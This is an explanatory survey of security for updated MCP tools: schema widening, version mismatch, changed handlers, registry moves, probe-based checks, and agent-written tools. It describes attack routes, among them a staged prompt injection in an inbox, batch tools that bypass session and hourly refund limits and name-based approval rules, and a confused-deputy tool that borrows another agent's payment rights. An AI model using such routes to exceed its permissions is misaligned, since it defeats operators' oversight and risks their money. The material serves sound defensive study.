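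Refusing the new schema might not have been enough either, because the release also introduced `set_config_value`, a tool that can change the default shell. An agent with permission to call it could influence which shell runs without using the `shell` argument. Desktop Commander advised users to change settings in a separate chat from their main work. Comparing the two versions of `execute_command` can't reveal this route. The user would still get a question about `set_config_value`, since the method counts each added tool as new authority, but they would have to notice its connection to the question about the `shell` argument.

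Ameur and colleagues checked five other real cases by hand. Firecrawl, a web-scraping service, added a `webhookUrl` field, and GitLab's server added `target_project_id`. Sentry, which tracks software errors, added `regionUrl`, and Notion's server changed a closed object to allow undeclared fields. The fifth case was also from Desktop Commander, which added an `isUrl` flag. In all six cases, the old calls stayed valid, so a client that checked only compatibility would have kept the approval. The researchers compared recorded tool lists without running the servers, so these cases show that new calls became acceptable, but not that anyone misused them.

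They also staged an attack on a test server that sends reports to a team's address. An update allowed other addresses, and a message in the inbox contained an instruction to forward reports outside the team. They replaced the language model with a script that always obeyed the instruction. Under the compatibility rule, the report went to an outside address. The test did not measure how often a real model would obey, but if one does, a client that relies on the schema to keep reports inside the team has no protection left.

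### When arguments constrain each other

Comparing arguments one at a time can miss a widening when a schema restricts how arguments can be combined, although it is simpler than comparing combinations.

Suppose the refund schema allows amounts up to 1,000 dollars but requires an `approval_code` for anything above 200, and an update removes only that requirement. The amount can still be anything from 0 to 1,000, and the code can still be any string or absent. Neither argument accepts a new value, but the agent can now request 500 dollars with no code. Ameur and colleagues give a smaller example, in which a schema that had required either an `id` or a `full_path` was changed so that a call could omit both.

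One-at-a-time comparison is safe if the old schema accepts every combination of individually acceptable values. In that case the set of combinations is the product of the sets for each argument, and the inclusion follows in three steps:

π_K[S′] ⊆ ∏ π_a[S′] ⊆ ∏ π_a[S] = π_K[S]

Here *a* runs over the coordinates in K. The first step always holds, because a set of combinations lies inside the product of its parts. The second step is the one-at-a-time comparison. The third, the condition on the old schema, is the one that fails in the approval-code example.

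Before applying this result, the software searches the old schema for keywords that can make one argument's allowed values depend on another argument, such as `anyOf` and `if`. If it finds one above a coordinate that matters, it reports "unknown", and the user has to decide.

Such keywords may soon be more common. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the July revision lets input schemas use any keyword from JSON Schema 2020-12. Caldeira's *Improving tool-call reliability with JSON Schema 2020-12* (2026) recommends using them to express rules that developers had previously left in a tool's description, and gives the example of a bank transfer tool whose schema requires an approval code for amounts above $10,000. This helps prevent bad calls but makes updates harder to compare automatically. The check returned "unknown" only 20 times for published servers, though most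 of those releases predate the July revision. It returned "unknown" for 135 of the 600 artificial changes that Ameur and colleagues generated to include more of these constraints.

Caldeira's example also shows how the definition can overstate a change. In the demonstration, two versions of the transfer tool share a ledger. The first version's schema requires the code, and the second's mentions it only in prose. When a 12,500-dollar transfer arrived without the code, the second schema accepted the call, but the ledger rejected it. Replacing the first schema with the second would count as amplifying under the definition, although no extra money could move. A client with access only to the schemas can't determine that the ledger will reject the transfer, so it has reason to ask.

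### What the machine-checked proof covers

Ameur and colleagues wrote a 117-line proof in Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step. It covers the definition of non-amplification, the condition for comparing arguments one at a time, and a result about long sequences of updates.

That last result concerns a tool that passes through versions S₀, S₁ and so on up to Sₙ, with the labels on its arguments unchanged and each step non-amplifying. Let P be the user's policy, a rule about which effective values are acceptable, and let Auth(S, P) be the set of calls that schema S accepts and P permits. Then

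π_K Auth(Sₙ, P) ⊆ π_K Auth(S₀, P)

If forty updates each pass the test, the latest version still allows no authority-bearing combination that the user did not accept at the start. If each version's set of such combinations contains the next version's, the first set contains the last, and applying the same policy to every version does not change that. This guarantee is useful because suppliers release updates so often.

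The proof assumes that each step was non-amplifying. A separate program has to establish this by deciding whether one schema accepts everything another does. The proof also assumes a fixed set of coordinates. New arguments, undeclared fields and effective values are covered only by reasoning on paper and a set of tests. A further result extends the guarantee from calls to their effects, but it fails if a changed handler does more than the values in the call permit.

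Deciding inclusion between schemas is difficult in its own right. *JSON Schema Inclusion through Refutational Normalization* (Baazizi, Ghelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the problem's complexity as EXPTIME-complete for classical JSON Schema, the versions up to Draft 7. An algorithm can always reach the right answer, but the time it needs may grow exponentially with the size of the schemas. Ameur and colleagues describe the problem as undecidable in general, which is too pessimistic for these versions.

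The existing software doesn't always reach a correct verdict. Baazizi and colleagues tested `jsonsubschema`, the program the tool-update check relies on, on 1,056 comparisons between successive versions of real schemas. It succeeded in 84% of them, gave a wrong verdict in 0.28%, and crashed or gave no verdict in the rest. Their own program succeeded in 99.7% and gave no wrong verdicts. However, their program handles older versions of JSON Schema than the one MCP uses by default, so a client would have to translate tool schemas before using it.

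If the checker returns no verdict, the user has to answer a question, but a wrong "yes" lets a widening through. Ameur and colleagues gave `jsonsubschema` 314 pairs in which one schema did not include the other, and it wrongly answered "yes" for 37 of them. After they corrected a fault in how it handles true-or-false values and added a random search for counterexamples, no wrong answers remained in that set.

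Their most informative test used schemas small enough for a computer to list every possible value, so the rule's results could be checked against an exact answer. Of 600 generated changes, 330 were amplifying, and an earlier version of their rule had let 27 of those through. In 24 of the 27, the update removed an argument from a closed object. The same could happen in the refund tool if the payment company deleted `currency`, an optional argument whose declared default is "USD". No new call would become valid, but the effective value of `currency` would change from "USD" to ⊥, and a refund that had defaulted to US dollars would be in whatever currency the server picks.

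These mistakes were in the part of the method that the Coq proof leaves out. After the correction, the rule missed none of the 330 and none of the 333 in a second set. The test excluded another 326 generated changes because there were too many possible values to list, so it covers large schemas less well.

### How often it happened in published servers

To find out whether such updates occur outside the laboratory, Ameur and colleagues collected the official reference servers and the 15 most downloaded third-party servers on npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. They included only servers that run on the user's own machine and listed their tools when given dummy credentials. They sampled up to 20 stable releases per package from between January 2025 and September 2026, installed each with the supporting software available on its release date, and requested its tool list. They obtained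 lists from 604 releases of 39 packages.

The 1,197 schema changes that they counted between successive releases break down as follows:

| | Official servers | Third-party servers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools with a changed input schema | 87 | 1,110 | 1,197 |
| Of these, backward compatible | 63 | 517 | 580 |
| Of the compatible changes, those that widen some coordinate | 34 | 378 | 412 |
| Of the compatible changes, those a name-based program flagged as adding or widening an authority-bearing argument | 0 | 84 | 84 |

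Of the compatible changes, 71% let at least one coordinate take a value it could not take before. That figure treats every argument as authority-bearing, even page limits, so it is not the share of updates that are dangerous. The most common changes were adding a field to a closed object (167), allowing a larger range of values for an existing argument (134), and opening a closed object (129). Some changes did more than one of these.

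How many of the changes carry real authority depends on human judgement. The name-based program flagged 84 changes by looking for telling words in argument names. To check it, two of the paper's three authors separately labelled 176 arguments, 44 that the program had flagged and 132 that it had not, without seeing the program's answers. They agreed on 84%, and the third author settled the 29 disagreements. Most of these arose because one annotator had answered "unsure" about borderline identifiers. They had discarded an earlier round of labelling because it went badly, and had rewritten the criterion.

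The annotators confirmed 66 of the 84 changes the program had flagged and found 10 it had missed, including an argument called `saveScript`, for a total of at least 76. The true total could be higher because they looked for misses only among newly added arguments, not among existing ones whose range had grown. Different annotators could also have reached a different total. These annotators had designed the method themselves, and they acknowledge that nobody can vouch for their independence.

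All 84 flagged changes came from 6 servers, and two packages account for 62 of them. One, a server for automating mobile phones, added the same two file-path arguments to 37 tools. The other added a region address to 15 tools. Each set of additions was arguably a single design decision counted many times. Without those two packages, 22 flagged changes remain.

The 84 flagged changes make up 14.5% of the 580 compatible ones. Ameur and colleagues repeatedly drew new sets of packages from their collection and recalculated this figure to see how much it depends on which packages were sampled. The results ranged from 3.5% to 25.2%.

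Even that range can't be generalized to all MCP servers, because the study favoured official and popular packages and left out servers reached over the web, servers that need a real login before they list their tools, and third-party servers written in Python. A payment company's refund tool would probably belong to one of the first two excluded groups. Ameur and colleagues also finalized their classification after seeing the data, although they had fixed the sampling plan beforehand. Liu and colleagues studied many more servers, but they classified changes by form rather than by what the new arguments control, so their data can't supply the missing rate.

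## How a tool can change behind an unchanged definition

Comparing two versions of a tool definition reveals only the changes written into it. Suppose `issue_refund` has always returned money to the card that paid for the order, and the payment company rewrites the handler to use whichever card the customer saved last. The name, description and input schema stay the same, and the agent sends the same $80 request. But the money can now go to a card that had nothing to do with the purchase, so the agent's authority has grown.

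This is one of three mechanisms by which a tool can change unnoticed, and they can occur together:

| Mechanism | What happens | In the retailer's system |
|---|---|---|
| Version mismatch | The model writes a call from one version's definition, and another version executes it | A refund waits for sign-off while the payment company returns to an older release |
| Changed handler | The code or its settings change, and the definition does not | Refunds go to the newest card |
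| Changed service or address | Something the handler relies on changes, or the server's name leads to a new address | The bank service behind the handler applies new rules |

### A call that runs under another version

A tool call doesn't identify which version of the definition the model read. The software that forwards the call picks a server afterwards, possibly hours later if the call needs approval, and the supplier may have changed the server by then.

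*When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* tested this with GitHub's MCP server, whose default for new repositories changed from public in version 1.3.0 to private in version 1.4.0. SamMorrowDrums (2026) proposed the safer default in *fix(repos): default create_repository to private when visibility omitted* because agents could otherwise publish source code by accident. The 1.4.0 definition states the new default, so a model creating a private repository can correctly omit the `private` argument. If that call reaches a server running 1.3.0, the repository will be public.

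The researchers produced this result with ordinary deployment software. They ran two copies of each version behind a load balancer, which spreads requests across copies of a server. Whenever a call written for the new version reached an old copy, that copy sent GitHub a request for a public repository. A local program intercepted these requests, so nothing was published. In a second test, the researchers replaced four copies of the new version with the old one while a call was waiting, and got the same result. Sending each client's requests to a copy of the matching version prevented the mismatch. Writing `private: true` in the call kept the repository private even when the versions didn't match.

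Notifying the client of a tool update may not protect a call that the model has already written. Researchers gave a GPT-5.6 model a tool that sent data to a safe default recipient if the call didn't name one. While each call waited for permission, they changed the default recipient and sent the standard notice that the tool list had changed. The agent software kept the original arguments, and all 12 waiting calls sent the data to the new recipient.

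The July 2026 revision of MCP may make mismatches more common. In earlier versions, a session could tie a client to one copy of a server. The revision removed these sessions (Model Context Protocol, 2026), so any copy can now handle any request. That makes servers easier to run, but during a gradual update, consecutive requests from one client can reach different versions of the server. In November, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision* that 400 of the 549 remote servers whose protocol they could identify still showed support only for the older protocol.

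### A new handler under the same definition

In the GitHub case, the definition changed along with the handler, so a check at the moment of execution could have detected the difference. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* describes two other servers whose behavior changed while the relevant definition stayed the same. One is the reference Git server, an official example that lets agents work with version-controlled files. A certain argument makes its 25 November 2025 release write a file, but the 18 December release rejects that argument. The other is DBHub, which lets agents query databases. In its read-only mode, version 0.22.2 accepted a command that changed the database, while version 0.22.6 refuses it.

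Both updates fixed security flaws, so upgrading reduced what an agent could do and downgrading would expand it again. A reviewer who compared only the definitions would not see either change.

A tool's behavior can also depend on the context in which its handler runs. In a test of OpenClaw, an agent wrote a request to list tasks while connected to an empty session. After a reconnection to another session, the same request, with an identical tool definition and arguments, returned a task from that session, where the agent had not been working.

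### Tying a call to the version it was written for

The paper's remedy is a rule called formation-consistent dispatch. When the model writes a call, trusted software records which version supplied the definition. The record may also name one successor, a specific other version that may take over. Let A₀ be the set containing the original version and any named successor, and A(t) the versions still allowed to run the call at time t. Then

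A(t₂) ⊆ A(t₁) ⊆ A₀ whenever t₂ ≥ t₁

Someone can withdraw a version from the set, but nobody can add one. The original version has priority, and the successor may run the call only after the original has fully retired, with no calls in progress and none whose outcome is unknown. A brief outage therefore doesn't send the call to the successor, because both versions might then carry out the same refund.

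If an employee approves a refund while only versions 1 and 2 are on record, and someone certifies version 3 the next day, using version 3 to run the refund would extend the approval to software the employee never considered. The rule requires a new call, with a new approval if the retailer's policy requires one. The paper acknowledges that a company would not need this restriction if it chose to approve any future version with acceptable effects.

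Before the record names a successor, software checks what that version would do with this particular call:

actual effects ⊆ predicted effects ⊆ approved effects

For a call that names only `project-x`, the approved effects might be creating that repository as private. A program predicts the effects from the successor's source code using a *profile*, a reviewed description of how one handler uses its arguments. The prediction must cover everything the handler might do within the profile's scope, even if that overestimates the effects. Version 1.4.0 passes for this call and version 1.3.0 fails. Both pass if the call includes `private: true`.

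To compare this with simpler policies, the researchers wrote and approved six calls under GitHub's version 1.4.0, then retired it and left only 1.3.0 available:

| Policy | Completed calls with `private: true` | Completed calls without it | Calls needing new approval | Requests for a public repository |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run only the original version | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Refuse the other release for every call | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 6 | 0 |
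| Accept the other release for every call | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Formation-consistent dispatch | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 | 0 |

The rule saved three approvals without letting a public repository through. The researchers chose two calls that would show a difference between the policies and ran each three times, so a company's saving would depend on how many of its waiting calls are safe under the other version.

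Writing a profile takes expert work, but one profile can serve many releases. The researchers wrote four profiles and applied them to 32 official releases. The profiles needed no changes for 29 of them. In the other three, DBHub's developers had moved the relevant code, and the software referred the decision to a person. The releases came from periods around known changes, so 29 of 32 isn't a general success rate. In a separate test, the researchers inserted 12 new calls to files, networks or other programs into the handlers, and the software detected all of them.

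The rule also slows the system. In a system spread over three virtual machines, it added about 10 milliseconds to each call when calls arrived one at a time. With 32 calls in progress at once, the system handled 63% as many calls per second as one without the rule.

Three limits matter more for the retailer. First, the rule protects only calls that are already waiting. A call written after an update goes to the new version, and whether that version is acceptable depends on whoever registered it. Second, the operator must list every setting, library and outside service that could change a call's meaning. Third, the check of actual against predicted effects is only as good as the profile. The retailer could manage this for software it runs, but it would need the payment company's cooperation for a handler on that company's machines.

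### Names and addresses that lead somewhere new

Many users find MCP servers through a public registry, which records each server's name, description, software packages and remote addresses, but not its tool definitions. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) collected the registry's records for all 21,643 servers in August 2026. Of these servers, 8,900 had more than one published version, and Kraishan compared each version with the next, for a total of 37,160 pairs.

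Of the 8,900 servers, 51% had changed their description, packages or addresses at some point. Kraishan classifies 41% as having changed "silently", meaning that the identifiers stayed the same while the meaning or destination changed. Every reworded description counts as a silent change, and 36% of the servers had reworded theirs, so the 41% figure is weak evidence of changes in what the tools do.

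A smaller group of 370 servers, or 4.2%, kept their names but moved a remote address to a different host. A client that follows the name will send its requests, and perhaps its credentials, to the new host, and the protocol does not notify it of the move. Kraishan expects that most of these moves were routine migrations, but points out that neither the registry nor a client can distinguish a migration from a takeover. Kraishan did not contact the servers, so the tools at the new addresses may work as before.

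These percentages exclude servers with only one published version. The 370 are 1.7% of the whole registry. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed the same registry for 89 days and found that three-quarters of the entries never changed. About 12% changed within 30 days, and the most active 5% of servers accounted for 61% of all changes. But Bharti warns against treating the stable entries as safe, because a supplier can change a tool without updating its registry entry.

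The response from a fixed address can also change. Wang and colleagues contacted the same 1,000 addresses on 24 October and 24 November 2026, sending each address one request in the old protocol and one in the new. In October, 422 of the servers that could be compared on both dates had shown support only for the old protocol. By November, 27 of these had begun to answer in the new one, 16 of them under a single domain. The number of unreachable addresses rose from 40 to 119. The researchers called no tools and did not establish why the answers changed, so the results do not show whether any tool behaved differently.

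### Repeating the same test calls

Someone has to call a tool to find out whether its behaviour has changed. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes software that does this with a stored set of test calls, or probes. When a company first accepts a tool, the software generates valid inputs from the tool's schema and records the answers. Later it sends the same inputs and compares the new answers with the recorded ones, ignoring details such as timestamps and the order of fields. Each comparison gives a distance from 0, for identical answers, to 1.

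Chen and colleagues used recorded probes to follow 59 read-only tools from 16 public servers for eleven weeks. They first ran each probe three times to measure how much a tool's answers varied anyway, then replayed the set eleven times. Seven tools moved beyond their normal variation, although the recorded server versions never changed:

- Three tools reported weather or air quality, so their answers changed with the data.
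- One tool recommended pages from Amazon's cloud documentation. Its distance rose from 0.10 after a day to 1.00 after 55 days, while two other tools on the same server stayed at 0. Chen and colleagues attribute the change to the documentation service behind the tool, but could not identify the cause.
- Three tools changed their error messages after the researchers reinstalled them at the same version. The servers depended on a validation library whose version their developers had not fixed, and the reinstallation brought in a different release.

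None of this is evidence of tampering. The software behind the last three tools did change, but the observed differences were in the wording of error messages. The researchers excluded three more tools because the apparent changes came from their own test setup, including a renamed folder on their machine. They chose reputable servers that needed no login, so the result of seven in 59 can't be generalized to all MCP tools, and the sample included no tools that move money or delete files.

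Kraishan scanned the source code of 14,353 servers for one form of tampering, tool descriptions containing hidden instructions to the model, and found none. The scan searched for known patterns, which disguised instructions could evade, and it recovered tool definitions from only 4,238 code repositories. The most obvious version of this attack therefore appears to be rare in the public registry, but the result does not rule out a malicious change to a handler.

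### Missed changes and false alarms

ProbeID needs a threshold, because some tools give varying answers even when nobody has changed them, and because a few probes are weak evidence. In its basic form, it accepts a tool if

average distance ≤ s + √(ln(2/δ) / 2m)

Here s is the tool's normal variation, m is the number of probes, and δ is the error rate the user will tolerate, which the researchers set at 0.05. The square root adds an allowance of 0.06 to s with 512 probes and 0.24 with 32. With one probe it adds 1.36, more than the largest possible distance, so the tool passes whatever it returns.

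That explains most of the results when Chen and colleagues applied such a threshold to their eleven-week data, with at most 32 probes per tool. Of the 59 tools, 55 passed, including four of the seven that had changed. Three of those four had a single probe each, and the fourth gave such variable answers that no change could have exceeded its threshold. Four tools failed, three because they had changed and one because of a timeout in the test setup.

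A controlled study of 38 tools showed this trade-off more clearly. Chen and colleagues altered the tools' answers in ways they had chosen in advance. When they changed every answer, the threshold caught the change in all 22 local tools that had enough different inputs to test properly. When they changed the answers to about one input in twenty, 14 of the 22 passed even with 512 probes, because the average distance of about 0.05 was within the allowance of 0.06. On the most variable weather tool, the threshold let through a version in which every answer was wrong.

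With the full number of probes, no unchanged tool failed, but tools with harmless updates often did. At the basic threshold, ProbeID refused all 16 tools whose answers changed because of reworded error messages, and five of the seven local tools whose answers gained an extra field. After seeing these results, Chen and colleagues added a stricter threshold, which caught the one-in-twenty changes that the basic one had missed but also refused every harmless update that altered an answer. Whether these refusals count as false alarms depends on what the user wants to know. ProbeID had correctly found a change, but someone still had to find out whether it mattered and, if it did not, record a new set of answers.

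In an experiment with a working agent, probing reduced the number of wrong answers the agent received from its tools but did not eliminate them. The agent used tools for mathematics, unit conversion, medical calculations and scientific computing in 16 tasks. The researchers replaced the servers with versions that kept the same tool definitions but gave some wrong answers. Without ProbeID, 93 of the 1,476 calls they could check returned a wrong value, affecting 15 tasks. With up to 512 probes per tool, 20 of 1,159 did, affecting 9 tasks, and ProbeID refused another 102 calls. It refused none when the servers were genuine. The benchmark recorded every task as successful in all conditions, so an overseer relying on its success score would not have noticed the wrong answers.

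All 20 remaining errors came from two tools that no number of repetitions would have caught. One calculated a property of a matrix that the agent had stored earlier. The probes named matrices that nobody had created, so the genuine and altered tools both returned a message that the matrix did not exist. The other tool converted several units at once. The software could generate only seven different probes for it, and none triggered a wrong answer. A smaller check, which required exact equality and used at most 32 probes per tool, did about as well overall, with 22 wrong calls and 8 affected tasks. It needed 8,412 probe calls, compared with 126,428 for the larger check.

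Probing also cannot detect effects that leave the answers unchanged. A tool that secretly sends customers' messages to a third party can still return the right result every time. If the tool was already compromised when the company recorded the tool's answers, ProbeID will treat the compromised behaviour as correct. A malicious supplier that learns to recognise the probes can answer them honestly and change the answers to other requests.

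For the retailer's refund tool, every probe on the live system would pay out money, so the retailer would need a test system from the payment company. Even there, if the handler returns only "refund issued", the response will be the same whichever card receives the money, so the probe would also have to check the receiving account. Its result would apply to real refunds only if the test system ran the same handler with the same settings.

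## What an agent gains by writing its own tools

An agent that repeats the same steps can save time by turning them into a tool. *Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems* (Kujanpää, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon did this with an agent that diagnoses alarms at warehouse loading docks, where a small fault can hold up the whole dock within minutes. The agent follows a written procedure with 44 decision points, such as whether an error rate has crossed a threshold. In the original system, a helper agent wrote new code to answer each one, which took 10 to 20 model turns every time, even though neither the procedure nor the database interface had changed.

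Amazon moved this work to before deployment. For each decision point, the helper agent works through three sample cases against live data and records details that the procedure omits, such as field names and data types. A second model writes a tool from the procedure and that record. Software then runs the tool on labelled cases. If any fail, a model diagnoses the fault and the second model tries again, for up to three rounds. Of the 44 tools in the deployed library, 42 passed every case in a separate test set. If a tool raises an error, the agent goes back to writing code for that decision.

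In production, the tools cut the median time per alarm by 42%. Their answers are short enough for the main agent to read directly, so the helper agent became unnecessary. Removing it cut the median by a further 62% in an offline comparison that kept the model the same. On 1,500 past alarms, the error rate also fell, from 2.8% to 1.8% with one model and from 1.7% to 0.8% with another. Because a tool gives the same answer to the same input, its logs showed that a data source had silently switched from percentages (75) to decimals (0.75).

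Other agents have gained less. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) found no detectable improvement in average scores on either of two benchmarks when agents used self-written tools instead of ordinary shell commands. On one benchmark, GPT-5.5 wrote 12 tools and reused only 6 in later tasks. Calls to the reused tools succeeded 83.7% of the time, compared with 88.3% for newly written commands. Amazon's agent repeats the same 44 decisions across thousands of alarms, and Amazon tested each tool on at least 100 labelled cases, so its results probably don't carry over to an agent whose tasks keep changing.

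Amazon's tools are also unusually easy to oversee, because each one returns a verdict and takes no action, and people decide which tools go into production. Tools that a refund agent wrote for itself would be harder to oversee because they would pay out money.

### Tools built only from approved tools

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes tool creation as expanding an agent's "capability boundary". One can argue that it need not expand what the agent can do to the outside world. Suppose a new tool only calculates and calls tools the agent already has. The agent could have requested any sequence of calls the tool makes, such as a lookup, a refund and an email, without it.

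Let T be the set of approved tools, and R(T) the set of outcomes the agent can reach by calling them in any order and as often as it likes. If a new tool p only calculates and calls tools in T, then

R(T ∪ {p}) = R(T)

This is because, in any run that uses p, we can replace each call to p with the calls that p made. The resulting run uses only the approved tools and ends the same way.

The equation assumes that the agent can make requests "as often as it likes". Let Rₖ(T) be the outcomes the agent can reach with at most k requests. One request to p may set off hundreds of calls, so Rₖ(T ∪ {p}) can be much larger than Rₖ(T). Every real agent has a limit on k, set by its budget, its time or the amount of text the model can handle. The argument also assumes that each safeguard treats a call from p exactly like the same call from the agent, and that p runs with the agent's permissions.

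### Five hundred refunds in one request

The retailer's batch tool, `issue_refunds`, only runs the existing refund handler on each order in a list. Suppose the agent misreads a product recall and decides that 500 customers are each owed 200 dollars. Every order cost at least that much, so the handler accepts all the refunds, which total 100,000 dollars. The agent could make the same mistake without the batch tool, but other limits might stop it partway through. The table assumes that the agent requests one refund at a time, a model step takes six seconds and the handler takes a tenth of a second per refund.

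| Safeguard | 500 separate requests | One request to `issue_refunds` |
|---|---|---|
| 200-dollar cap per refund | Every refund passes | Every refund passes |
| Sign-off for refunds over 200 dollars | Not triggered | Not triggered |
| Session limit of 50 model steps | Stops the agent after 10,000 dollars | Does not stop it |
| Harness limit of 20 refund calls an hour | Stops the agent after 4,000 dollars | Counts one call at most |
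| An employee who watches the log | Has 50 minutes to notice | Has 50 seconds |

The 50-step limit protected money only incidentally, because each refund took a step. The batch tool removes that protection by issuing many refunds in one step. The hourly limit fails because the harness counts requests before the batch tool splits its single request into 500 refunds. If the retailer moved the counter into the refund handler, the limit would stop either route after 20 refunds.

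The reviewer has to check how many times the new tool can act before anyone can step in, as well as whether it can reach a new outcome. A reviewer who checked only for new outcomes would approve the tool, because it adds none.

### Rules that match tool names

The batch tool also has a new name, so safeguards that check for specific tool names can miss it. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes an approval policy that scans the code an agent has just written and pauses for approval if it finds a call to a sensitive tool. If the retailer has listed only `issue_refund` as sensitive, the scan would not flag code that calls `issue_refunds`, because the refunds happen inside the new tool's handler. The retailer would have to list the new tool as well, or scan its source code.

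*Agentao* (2026), a harness for tool-using agents, gives each tool an entry with its own name, read-only flag and confirmation requirement. With such entries, a person or program has to set the confirmation requirement again for every new tool, and a mistake would drop a check that the original tool had.

The retailer could reject any tool name that isn't on an approved list, which would block `issue_refunds` until someone reviewed it. Or a new tool could inherit the strictest rule of any tool it calls, so that a tool that makes a batch of sensitive calls is also treated as sensitive. Inheritance works only if the software can reliably determine what a tool calls.

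### When another agent runs the tool

Suppose the refund agent writes `close_case(order_id)`, which issues any refund due and files a note. The retailer puts it in a library that a finance agent also uses. The finance agent has a tool that the refund agent lacks, `pay_supplier`, which can send any amount to any account. The refund agent can add a call to `pay_supplier` inside `close_case`. If `close_case` runs with the permissions of whichever agent calls it, the added call fails when the refund agent runs the tool but succeeds when the finance agent does.

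The finance agent is then what Hardy (1988) called a confused deputy, a program with permissions that another program lacks and tricks it into using. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes prompt injection, in which text that a model reads contains hidden instructions, as the same problem with the model as the deputy. A refund agent that has obeyed a customer's hidden instruction could pass the attack on to the finance agent through a tool, even though the finance agent never reads the customer's message.

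Running a shared tool with its author's permissions creates the opposite problem. If the finance agent writes a tool that calls `pay_supplier`, any agent allowed to use the tool can pay suppliers through it. A cautious retailer could run shared tools with only the permissions that the author and caller both hold. Neither agent could then use the other's permissions, but some useful tools would stop working.

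### The access matrix

The retailer would like to know in advance whether the right to call `pay_supplier` can ever reach the refund agent. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, studied this question for computers with many users. They represented a system's permissions as a table, the access matrix, with a row for each program or user that can act (a subject) and a column for each thing it can act on (an object). Subjects count as objects too, but the retailer's table needs only the columns for tools:

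| | `issue_refund` | `pay_supplier` | `close_case` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund agent | call | no rights | own, call |
| Finance agent | no rights | call | call |

The matrix changes only through commands that the system's designer has defined. A command tests whether certain rights are present and, if they all are, carries out a fixed series of steps. Each step enters or deletes a right, or creates or destroys a subject or object. Writing a tool could be a command that creates an object and enters `own` and `call` in the author's cell. Another command could represent the confused deputy:

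```
command BORROW(author, user, written, target)
  if own in (author, written) and
     call in (user, written) and
     call in (user, target)
  then
    enter call into (author, target)
    delete call from (author, target)
end
```

With the table above, `BORROW` briefly gives the refund agent the right to call `pay_supplier`, then removes it. Harrison and colleagues use the same technique for a program that reads a file through another program, and they count even a temporary entry as a leak.

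In their definition, a command leaks a right if it can enter that right into a cell that did not contain it. A starting matrix is unsafe for the right if some sequence of commands leads to a leak, and safe otherwise. Leaks aren't always bad, since any useful system passes some rights around. The test is useful only after the designer removes the subjects that are trusted to hand out the right.

### Why no algorithm can always tell

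No algorithm can decide safety for every protection system and every starting matrix. Harrison and colleagues proved this by showing that a protection system can imitate any Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols along an endless tape:

- Each tape cell is a subject, and each subject owns the next one, which keeps the cells in order.
- A subject's rights over itself record the symbol in its cell. The subject at the machine's current position also has a right that stands for the machine's internal state.
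- Each move of the machine is a command that deletes the old symbol and state and enters the new ones. If the machine moves past the last cell, the command creates another subject.

At most one command can run at any moment, so the matrix reproduces the machine's steps exactly. The right that stands for the machine's final state leaks if and only if the machine reaches that state. No algorithm can decide for every Turing machine whether that happens, so none can decide safety for every protection system. The same construction yields a fixed protection system for which no algorithm can decide safety for every starting matrix.

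A designer may still be able to prove that a particular system is safe. Harrison and colleagues compare this to proving that the grammar of a particular programming language is unambiguous, which people have done for some languages even though no algorithm can test every grammar for ambiguity.

They also found a restricted case that an algorithm can decide, in which every command performs only one step. If g is the number of kinds of right, and S₀ and O₀ are the starting sets of subjects and objects, then the shortest route to a leak takes no more than

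g(|S₀| + 1)(|O₀| + 1) + 1

commands before the one that leaks. The retailer's example has two kinds of right, two subjects and five objects, which gives 2 × 3 × 6 + 1 = 37. But an agent that writes tools falls outside this case. Creating a tool and giving its author the right to call it takes at least two steps in one command, and a one-step command cannot do both.

Forbidding new subjects and objects also makes safety decidable, but the problem is then PSPACE-complete, so known methods can take exponential time. According to *Safety Analysis in the NGAC Model* (2025), Tripunitara and Li later resolved ambiguities in the theory's original definitions and corrected errors in several widely circulated proofs.

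### Take-grant

Researchers responded to the negative result by looking for systems with simpler rules. Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, describes one in which permissions form a graph. Each arrow runs from a holder to the thing it has rights over, and only four rules can change the graph:

- Take: a subject with the "take" right over something can copy any right that it holds.
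- Grant: a subject with the "grant" right over something can give it any right the subject holds.
- Create: a subject can create a new subject or object, with any rights over it.
- Remove: a subject can give up its own rights.

Suppose the refund agent can grant rights to the finance agent but can't take any from it. The refund agent can still get the finance agent's right to `pay_supplier` if the finance agent cooperates. The refund agent creates a shared folder, with take and grant rights over it, and gives the finance agent the right to grant to the folder. The finance agent then puts its right to `pay_supplier` in the folder, and the refund agent takes it out. So if every party cooperates, rights can move in both directions between two agents even when the original permission allows only one.

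In the take-grant model, whether a subject can obtain a right is decidable. In a graph made up only of subjects, one of them can obtain a right if some subject already holds it and a chain of take or grant arrows, pointing either way, links the two. A computer can check this by searching the graph in time proportional to its size. Graphs that include passive objects need extra conditions, but the check still takes linear time. Creating more objects doesn't make the question harder, because the model's four fixed rules give a designer no way to build a Turing machine.

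Snyder also asked when someone could steal a right, meaning obtain it without any of its original owners granting it. A thief who lacks the right needs a way to gain the take right over an owner. The owner may even help by granting a different right, since it could be "duped into participating", much as the finance agent is when it runs `close_case`.

Take-grant gives a fast answer but describes the system more crudely. A subject that can grant an agent any one of its rights can grant all of them, so the retailer could not write a rule that lets reading rights pass but not payment rights. Neither take-grant nor the access matrix represents how often an agent uses a right, so neither would distinguish one refund from 500.

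### When the tool can run any program

The access matrix leaves out what programs compute. Franco and Gershenson (2026) include it in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*. Their agent repeatedly has a computer run a program and adds the result to its context. It becomes unsafe if it requests a dangerous program or one that behaves identically. They construct an agent that runs a harmless program and, if that program finishes, runs a dangerous one. Predicting whether this agent is safe means predicting whether the harmless program will finish, which no algorithm can do in general. *SoK* (2025) gives a similar proof that no algorithm can determine, for every agent, whether it will stay within a fixed set of permissions.

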